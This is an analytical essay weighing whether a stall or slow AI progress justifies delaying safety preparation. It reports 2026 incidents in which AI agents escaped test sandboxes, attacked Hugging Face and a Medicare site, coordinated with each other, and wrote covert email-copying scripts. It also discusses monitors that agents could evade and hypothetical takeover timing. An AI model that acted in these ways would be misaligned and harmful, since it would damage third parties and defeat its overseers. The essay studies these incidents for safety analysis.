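Measurements from the autumn of 2026 show no stall, and the current dispute is about how much progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's perplexity figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

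According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. One possible cause of such an artefact is a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. That change might distort comparisons with the oldest models, but it would not easily explain a bend in 2026.

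A more natural explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw thinks the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. gw considers this the leading explanation, but not a certain one. Pachocki's account is compatible with it, since he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. If gw is right, the rapid progress is temporary. The stall was temporary too, and OpenAI made up most of the progress it had missed within a few months of the stall's end.

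Anthropic's models may have a similar history. Naam reports that METR estimates the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judges that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. The industry's best score has not sped up twice. On this reading, Anthropic was late to large-scale training on reasoning, and there is no sign yet of AI improving itself in a runaway loop.

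Results in mathematics are harder to dismiss as a quirk of an index. *AI #196*, Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter from late November, reports a proof by Claude and Levent Alpoge of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. The timing affected the mood around OpenAI's disclosure. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune story, says that the proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research had spooked many people in the industry.

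Usefulness has changed less evenly. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest leading model, is more intelligent than its predecessors but worse at many practical things. Someone who used it only for office work might conclude that progress had stopped.

### The best case for slower progress

Naam supports that complaint with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies. By his reading, the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, about sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He thinks benchmarks over-represent tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that real work is messier.

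A gap of that size matters less than it appears to if it stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about twenty months at five index points per doubling and 15 points a year. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continued for years, dangerous systems would arrive much later than the benchmarks suggest. But four months is a short period, and researchers may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. Even on his figures, progress has been slower than forecast but has not stalled.

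The other argument that AI progress is slowing concerns data and computing power. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the conclusions of a twelve-person panel that Stanford convenes every five years. The panel thinks that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. OpenAI published its steep pretraining curve twelve days after the panel reported, so the data shortage has not stopped pretraining there, though the point about cost still stands.

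How soon developers would feel a shortage of data depends on whether they can do more with the data they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of the public data sets and model designs available from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. So developers have gained a lot by filtering and choosing text, without needing a vast new supply of it. If they have already done most of the useful filtering, the gains from better data, the larger of the two, will run out. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards and can't show how much gain is left.

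Reinforcement learning may also have given a one-off boost. It started with a very small share of developers' computing power, so they could multiply that share many times in a year or two. Once it uses as much computing power as pretraining, its use can grow only as fast as the total. In a 2026 discussion of his work on AI and computing power on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. Ord's forecast can be tested within a year or two, but LeCun's is harder to test because a language model could keep improving for a long time and still fall short of what he means by human-level.

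Together, these arguments make a slowdown in the next few years plausible, but no measurement so far shows that one has started.

### How long a stall has to last

When progress slows, nobody can tell at first whether it is a plateau or an ordinary lull, but this becomes clearer with time because lulls end. Suppose someone who remembers past false alarms gives a new slowdown a 10% chance of being a plateau, and half of the remaining lulls end in every six-month period. Each six months that the slowdown lasts then doubles the odds of a plateau. The probability rises from 10% to 18% after six months, 31% after a year, 47% after eighteen months and 64% after two years.

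The six-month figure is a guess, but it roughly fits the index, whose slow patch in 2025 lasted about that long. Pretraining would need a longer figure, since OpenAI's stall there lasted almost three years. If it took a year for half of lulls to end, the same person would need a little over three years of flat results before a plateau became more likely than not. For overall capability, eighteen months to two years seems a fair minimum to set in the definition. A shorter stall should still shift people's views slightly.

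Evidence about the cause of a stall could settle the matter sooner. If a company trained a model with ten times the usual computing power, its best data and every post-training technique it had, and saw no improvement, that would be stronger evidence than another year without progress in which nobody tried. The same failure at two rival companies would be stronger still. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help by showing how much improvement came with each increase in computation.

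### Starting now or in ten years

Even if the plateau is real, the case for early preparation can remain strong. Suppose a preparation takes ten years and danger is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next twenty. Waiting ten years to start would raise the chance that danger arrives before the preparation is finished from 50% to 100%.

Now suppose a stall delays the danger, so that it is equally likely to arrive at any point between years ten and forty. People who start preparing now finish in year ten, so the chance that the danger comes first is 0%. People who start in ten years finish in year twenty, a third of the way through that period, so the chance is 33%. Waiting still adds 33 percentage points of risk, compared with 50 without the stall.

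Preparations with short lead times gain much more from the stall:

| Preparation | When danger may come | Danger first if people start now | Danger first if they start in ten years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes ten years | Years 0 to 20 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Takes ten years | Years 10 to 40 | 0% | 33% | 33 points |
| Takes three years | Years 0 to 20 | 15% | 65% | 50 points |
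| Takes three years | Years 10 to 40 | 0% | 10% | 10 points |

After the stall, people can wait seven years to start the preparation that takes three years without adding risk, but any delay in starting the preparation that takes ten years adds risk.

The stall lowers the chance that danger arrives within the next twenty years (A) from 100% to 33%. But it also raises the share of harm that only early work can avert (S) from 50% to 100%, because even an immediate start came too late for half of the possible dates before the stall and is in time for all of them afterwards. By the earlier formula, the expected harm from waiting therefore falls by only a third, although A falls by two-thirds.

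The example also assumes that everyone knows the stall is real. If there is a 30% chance that it is only a lull and the old dates still hold, the chance that danger comes first is 15% if work starts now and 53% if it waits. Waiting therefore adds 38 points of risk. A measure that is worth its burdens only if an early start cuts risk by at least 45 points should start before the stall but wait after it. One that needs only a 20-point cut should start immediately, with or without the stall.

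### Buying time or removing the danger

Some people hope that a stall would be more than a delay. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy us, which the paper calls a technical plateau. Humanity might ban AI research. Powerful AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. The paper accepts that a true technical plateau would require "very little of us", and that safety work could then turn to smaller harms such as misinformation.

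Advocates of early preparation doubt that AI will stall before it becomes dangerous, for three reasons. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in control of weapons and much of the economy could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. And such systems seem to be on the way, since accuracy has improved predictably with computing power.

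The first reason is the most open to dispute. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and that adding agents in parallel speeds up work but helps much less with solving harder problems. He admits he has less experimental data than he would like. But his argument doesn't apply to the second reason, which doesn't depend on runaway improvement. A plateau would remove that danger only if it held below human level, and human brains are proof that human-level intelligence is physically possible.

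Cappelen and colleagues also consider the view that planning can't come from scaling and the worry that human text will run out. They reply that these may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. That is a fair reply to the question of whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, but the next few decades matter more for deciding when to prepare. If a stall moved every dangerous system at least a century away, a ten-year preparation could wait for decades. A stall can therefore defeat the case for starting now without removing the danger, as long as it is much longer than the longest lead time and people can tell that it is.

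Their arithmetic shows how strong the evidence from a stall would have to be to do more than that. They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the ones before it have failed. One of their imaginary forecasters gives technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, so the chance of destruction is 21.6%. If a long stall persuaded this forecaster to raise technical plateau to 50%, the total would fall to 12%. To get it below 1%, the forecaster would need to be about 96% sure that a barrier exists and will hold for thousands of years. A stall of a few years could not justify that confidence by itself, and a good explanation of the barrier would be stronger evidence.

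The cause of a stall also affects what follows it. Cappelen and colleagues note that science depends on funding, talent and norms, which blurs the line between scientific and social barriers. Pachocki, for instance, wants developers to agree on limits, measured partly by perplexity, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such an agreement would deliberately stop progress on that measure. The pause would be valuable because people had chosen it for a purpose, but it would last only as long as the agreement. If rivals kept buying chips in the meantime, the end of the agreement might bring the kind of sudden catch-up that gw describes at OpenAI.

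The significance of a stall also depends on how capable models are when it begins. A stall in 2019 would have left the world with models that could barely write a paragraph, whereas one that began in December 2026 would leave it with models that Pachocki credits with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz reports that early that month three American government bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in breaking codes, and large technology companies called for a rapid move to stronger encryption. During the stall, existing models would keep getting cheaper and spreading to more people, and developers would keep finding better ways to use them. Preparing against misuse of these models would be no less urgent.

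Finally, a stall could end with a different kind of AI, if LeCun is right that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. Research that depends on the details of today's models, such as studies of how they write out their reasoning, might then be of little use, and so might those models' record of good behaviour. Testing bodies, accident-reporting laws and people trained to judge evidence would probably still be useful. After a two-year stall, it would make sense to move some money to them from research on the details of today's models.

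## Whether slow and visible progress would give enough warning

A stall would give people more time to prepare by stopping progress. Many people who want to hold back on early preparation, including Hanson, instead expect AI to keep improving, but gradually enough for people to deal with each problem before a worse one arrives. Slow growth in capabilities would allow this only if people outside the AI companies can see what the systems are doing and somebody acts on what they see. A company could improve its models slowly and tell nobody about their faults, or a fault could get worldwide news coverage and stay unfixed.

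Suppose AI systems spend 24 months in a middle period, when they can do real damage but nothing irreversible. A round of correction consists of noticing a fault, agreeing that it matters and fixing it. People get twelve rounds before the period ends if each takes two months, but only two if each takes a year. Halving the speed of progress doubles the number of rounds, but so does halving the time each one takes.

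### Microsoft and the dragons

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long middle period of this kind. They say Microsoft is already in one, because nobody could easily shut it down or control it like a simple tool, yet it couldn't take over the world.

The comparison with Microsoft assumes that AI systems will stay powerful but containable for long enough to give useful warning. Microsoft has been at that stage for decades, whereas an AI system that is still improving might pass through it in a couple of years. The comparison also takes for granted the restraints on Microsoft, whose employees can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign, and depend on the rest of society. An AI system has none of these restraints unless somebody builds them. Fixing the faults that appear while systems are still containable won't help much unless they are the same ones that would be catastrophic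 later.

To answer the objection that AI might improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who try to enslave dragons. They argue that how fast the dragons grow up hardly matters, because mature dragons "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow-growing ones could be made safer.

The dragon story depends on four assumptions: the dragons are hostile from the start, they hide it while they are young, their keepers can't tame them, and they all agree on when to attack. Extra time is useful unless all four are true, because a young dragon that burns down a barn reveals that the others may be hostile, and keepers who can tame a young dragon have longer to do it.

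Smooth progress could still end in a sudden change. Suppose an AI with bad goals would try to seize power only if it thought it was more likely than not to succeed. Its chances might climb from 1% to 49% over five years while its behaviour looked just like that of an AI with good goals. But for there to be no incidents, every such system would have to judge its chances well. If 1,000 systems each had a one-in-200 chance of misjudging and trying too early, the probability that none did would be less than 1%, assuming their mistakes were independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Barnett and colleagues should therefore expect plenty of small, visible failures before any large one, while someone who thinks such AIs would wait until they were likely to succeed should expect few failures that reveal serious motives.

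### Why a visible sign may not settle anything

Even a stream of visible failures helps only if people agree on what they mean. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this, citing a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did so when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, none of the students reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

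If three students acted independently and each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it 98% of the time, but someone reported it in only three of every eight groups. Each student was looking at the others to see whether this was an emergency, while trying to look calm.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because it lets people leave without looking foolish. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. He expects AI to produce evidence like the smoke but never a shared signal like the alarm, because people can respond to each impressive result by saying the task was easier than they had thought, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. He adds that the people closest to a breakthrough know far more than everyone else, so outsiders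 will still think it is decades away. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his prediction that people who wait for agreement will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

Experts could reduce the ambiguity by saying beforehand what would alarm them, but few do. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI couldn't manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Yudkowsky's account leaves out the role of practice, since people leave the building when an alarm rings partly because they have rehearsed it since childhood. The commenter suggested that people could pick a signal for AI, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train themselves to respond to it.

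The essay is about signs that human-level AI is near. An accident is a different sort of sign because it has a date, a victim and a financial cost, and it is harder to explain away than a chess match. Several accidents happened in 2026.

### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, which OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

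On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server, and the note grew into a message board that OpenAI hadn't intended. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both behaviours in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the staff on call traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity took the server down. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, which erased the message board, but the agents had a new board and internet access that same day. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

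OpenAI had about six weeks of warning from the first unauthorised internet access, or two weeks from the alert. That was plenty of time to stop a test. The warning failed because the people who saw the behaviour in May did not handle the outage in July, and the managers in charge of the July repair didn't know what the message board meant. The repair addressed a security fault but did not change the agents' behaviour, so it lasted less than a day.

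Outsiders learned about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the agent. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

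These events support Barnett and colleagues in one respect. Eight months after they wrote that AI systems would become able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, agents did roughly that, and people found out and survived. The agents also didn't look much like AIs patiently waiting for the right time to act. Many of them already had the answer they were supposed to find, and kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Some refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data.

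Other details favour the pessimists. The agents shared work, passed on stolen access and adopted each other's goals, although OpenAI hadn't set them up to cooperate. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real systems, paused, and then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. The dragon story depends on separate systems combining against their keepers, and these agents learned to combine without any long-standing hostility.

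For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff should now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. A company that responds this quickly could therefore act in time, but that is because researchers had already built most of the monitoring. OpenAI was using it on many of its training runs and hadn't switched it on for these tests. If the same alarm had depended on research that nobody had yet done, a day's notice would have been too short.

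### Three months to reach the prime minister

The other well-documented case of 2026 did much less damage but took far longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics site belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that a minister released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

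OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's address for tip-offs from the public. The agency saw the email the next day, confirmed the fault on 15 September and rated the incident low impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

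That is 92 days from the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and about 29 more to report it, and the remaining nine passed inside the Australian government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

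This is a serious problem for the idea that outsiders will see trouble coming, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and nobody else could have searched them. In the week before the inquiry's hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Australia had set up an institute for this kind of event early in 2026, but it had no part in the first nine days. The agency thought of contacting the institute only when a text message from a minister's office prompted it. A practice run would have exposed this sort of failure.

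Later responses were faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that after another hack in the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to alarms that now go off during training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address, but had never run them. A company that reports near misses gives much better warning than one that waits for victims to complain, but OpenAI was still choosing what to report.

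The number of warnings depends on who counts them. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) cites a database in Vienna that has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The two must be using very different definitions, and a rising count may also mean that more people are looking. Someone who wants to wait for a clear upward trend should choose a definition now, because the two counts already disagree widely on how common the problem is.

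### Agreement about the smoke

Yudkowsky's forecast has had mixed results. He thought fear of looking foolish would keep people quiet, but by late 2026 there was little sign of that. Hubinger wrote publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway called for laws to keep models that fail safety tests off the market. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in one exit poll for the American midterm elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though voters can dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

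People still disagree about what the incidents mean, which he did predict. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the talk of rogue agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. Australia's deputy prime minister said the impact of the Medicare breach was "relatively minor", in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, while the prime minister called it "obviously unacceptable". These statements are mostly compatible. A badly designed test can lead an agent to do something dangerous without any ill will, and a breach can do little harm and still be a worrying sign. But people who would rather not act can use some of these statements as a respectable reason not to.

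### Pauses and promises

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment. Even so, in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. This time it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

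The pauses show that a leading company will stop work after an alarming event, which sceptics of company promises had reason to doubt. It is harder to say whether 11 days was enough. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had said that a pilot review earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

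Governments had to rely on the companies even more. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and a board committee to see that problems get fixed. These measures are sensible and would cover much of what went wrong in July. But the accord is one page long and has no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A federal task force that he announced on 4 October has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

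Legislation has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. It was still in committee on 26 November.

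Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that helped prompt it. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so much of the text presumably already existed. If so, earlier drafting made a fast reaction possible, but the drafters had prepared for a different kind of accident.

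The new Congress may do more. Democrats won both houses in November, and Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has promised comprehensive legislation. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the commerce committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Democrats were already arguing about whether a new committee should handle AI. Australia plans its own AI safety law for 2027.

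### How fast a response would have to be

The events of 2026 show that warnings work but come late. OpenAI had signs weeks before the attack but made all the important changes afterward, including those to its monitoring, its training and its rules for raising the alarm. That delay was acceptable for a break-in at a software company but would not be acceptable for a catastrophe.

| Response | Counted from | Time taken |
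|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins to stop the tests behind the attack | A team sees unauthorised internet access in late May | About eight weeks |
| OpenAI tells Australia about the Medicare breach | The breach | 83 days |
| OpenAI tells New South Wales about a later hack | The hack | Within 48 hours |
| OpenAI tightens its defences and resumes training | The start of the September pause | 11 days |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord | OpenAI's admission in July | 70 days |
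| The House votes on the AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's admission in July | Still in committee after four months |

These times come from a year of fast progress, so they don't show what would happen if AI improved slowly, but they do show how slow progress would have to be to give enough warning. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, after OpenAI rebuilt its server that month. On 9 July one of them broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and on 11 July the attack on Hugging Face began. A safeguard against that kind of failure has to work within hours, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be fast enough if people obeyed it. Waiting for a warning sign before switching on such a safeguard is reasonable only for someone who already has it, has tested it and knows who is allowed to shut the agents down.

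For law and public institutions, the relevant period is closer to two years. If Congress passed something like the Kill Switch Act early in 2027, the rules would be due 90 days later, and a testing body might need another year to hire and train its staff, so it would be ready around the middle of 2028, two years after the attack. Waiting would have been safe if no system able to cause a catastrophe appeared before then. At the recent pace, the length of task that models can complete would have grown about sixty-fold over those two years.

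Supporters of waiting could reasonably ask for another chance, since institutions often handle a second accident better than the first, and OpenAI's improvement from 83 days to two is evidence of that. Their case would be stronger if the company responsible for the next serious escape noticed it within hours, told the people affected within days, and let outsiders confirm the repair before resuming work. It would also be stronger if the United States had binding rules on reporting and outside testing by the summer of 2027, a year after the attack. If the next escape again comes to light through its victim, or Congress is still arguing about committees by that summer, the case for building these safeguards before a warning becomes stronger, however slowly models improve.

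## Whether alignment methods keep working in more capable models

Slow institutions matter less if ordinary alignment methods keep working, because fewer accidents will need a response. Garriga-Alonso and others who want to hold back expect this, which would mean a small F (the chance that ordinary methods fail) in the earlier formula. Their main evidence is that successive models have mostly behaved better as they became more capable. But models can improve this way for several reasons, and only some of those reasons support expecting the same from future models.

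### What would count as evidence

A run of good results is evidence that alignment methods keep working as models become more capable if developers apply the same methods to more capable models, test them in situations that training did not cover, and find that bad behaviour falls or stays flat. For example, suppose a developer trains a model not to delete files without permission. If the model also asks before it cancels a customer's order, without being trained to, its training has generalised a little. If a much more capable successor, trained in the same way, still asks in situations new to both models, the method has also generalised across capability levels.

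The evidence that alignment methods keep working in more capable models is weaker if developers add a new remedy for every new fault. That shows they can repair the faults they notice, which won't help with faults they can't see. The evidence is also weaker if the later models aren't more capable, because the methods haven't been tested on a harder problem, or if the tests resemble the training, because a model can then pass by repeating what it has practised.

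"Flat" has to refer to the rate per opportunity. If a model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 10,000, and people give its successor a hundred times as many tasks, a flat rate would produce a hundred times as many incidents. Total harm would grow even though the methods had generalised.

### Better scores with each release

Leike's optimism in *Alignment is not solved* rests mainly on comparing models Anthropic released over six months of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both 22 May), and Opus 4.5 (24 November) was better still. He judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be as well aligned as Opus 4.5. The rate of "agentic misalignment", a group of behaviours that includes blackmail, fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. He adds that fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions all suggested the same trend.

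The comparison comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a recent version. Anthropic runs about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios twice each, for about 3,200 sessions per model. An investigator model writes the users' messages, invents tools and their results, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. Some sessions use real computers isolated from the outside world. In 163 scenarios, the model being tested takes over real work at a point where it would have a particularly good chance to undermine Anthropic or its safety research. A judge model then scores each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, with 10 as the worst score.

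Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on the broad measure of misaligned behaviour, and it cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. Three months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, on a scale that starts at 1, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its results. Such averages are hard to interpret because 1.4 could mean that every session scored about 1.4, or that 4% scored 10 and the rest scored 1. The second would be much more worrying.

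Anthropic warns that the scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models in the same audit. Comparing Opus 4 with Opus 5 therefore means linking comparisons from successive audits, which is valid only if each version of the audit measures roughly the same thing. The investigators and the judge for Opus 5 were also Claude models, so they might overlook a fault that Claude models share.

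The trend partly satisfies the criterion. Opus 5 behaved better than Opus 4.8 and is substantially more capable, although it is only about as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic says its tests don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, and that many of them cover behaviour it doesn't directly train against. The evidence is weakest for the condition that the same methods were used. Leike says that agentic misalignment disappeared after his colleagues made training data to address it. The fix then held through several stronger models, which is evidence that fixes for known faults can last, a narrower claim than that a general method keeps working without additions.

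A test of resistance to outside manipulation gives firmer numbers. Anthropic had professional attackers hide instructions in web pages and on screens in 129 environments that its models never saw in training. Without extra safeguards, and when the models reasoned before acting, the attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.9% against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 is far more capable than Opus 4.8 but was hardly more resistant, while Sonnet 5, which does worse than both on Anthropic's hacking tests, resisted best. Greater capability doesn't seem to have stopped the training method from working or made it unnecessary. The results probably depended on how Anthropic trained each model, so developers have to get the training right every time.

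### Incidents outside the audits

Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of new models, and found that Opus 5 tried to bypass a safety filter or network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. An early version guessed common passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. In an audit session, Opus 5 was reminded that deleting data required fresh confirmation from the user. It quoted the reminder in its reasoning, but treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic says that in the incidents from staff use, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

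Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft of the assessment against internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the audit had limited coverage of settings where several AI agents work together, and Anthropic agreed. The gap was important because a model that behaves well alone can still go along with a group, and that same month hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face.

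Six days after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were taking hacking tests with their safeguards deliberately off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute intentionally gave it internet access.

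The search that found the first three incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026. At least one break-in had already happened, without anyone at Anthropic knowing, when the company published several of its reassuring assessments that year.

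These cases are weaker evidence about motives than they may look. If a model told to hack a target attacks a real machine because it thinks the machine is part of the exercise, it has misunderstood its surroundings. Attacking a machine it knows is real would be a worse fault. Either way, the audits hadn't prepared Anthropic for what happened.

### From "very low" to "low"

The incidents changed Anthropic's official view of the risk from misaligned models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models available in the summer of 2025. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic kept "very low" but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. It had found that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, hidden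 what they were doing, though it didn't think these behaviors made serious harm much more likely.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | All models on release | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
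| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic left the rating unchanged for Opus 5 because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, had no more worrying alignment properties, and gave no new reason to fear that it was hiding something. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests. The higher rating was in place before Claude Opus 5.5 came out later that month.

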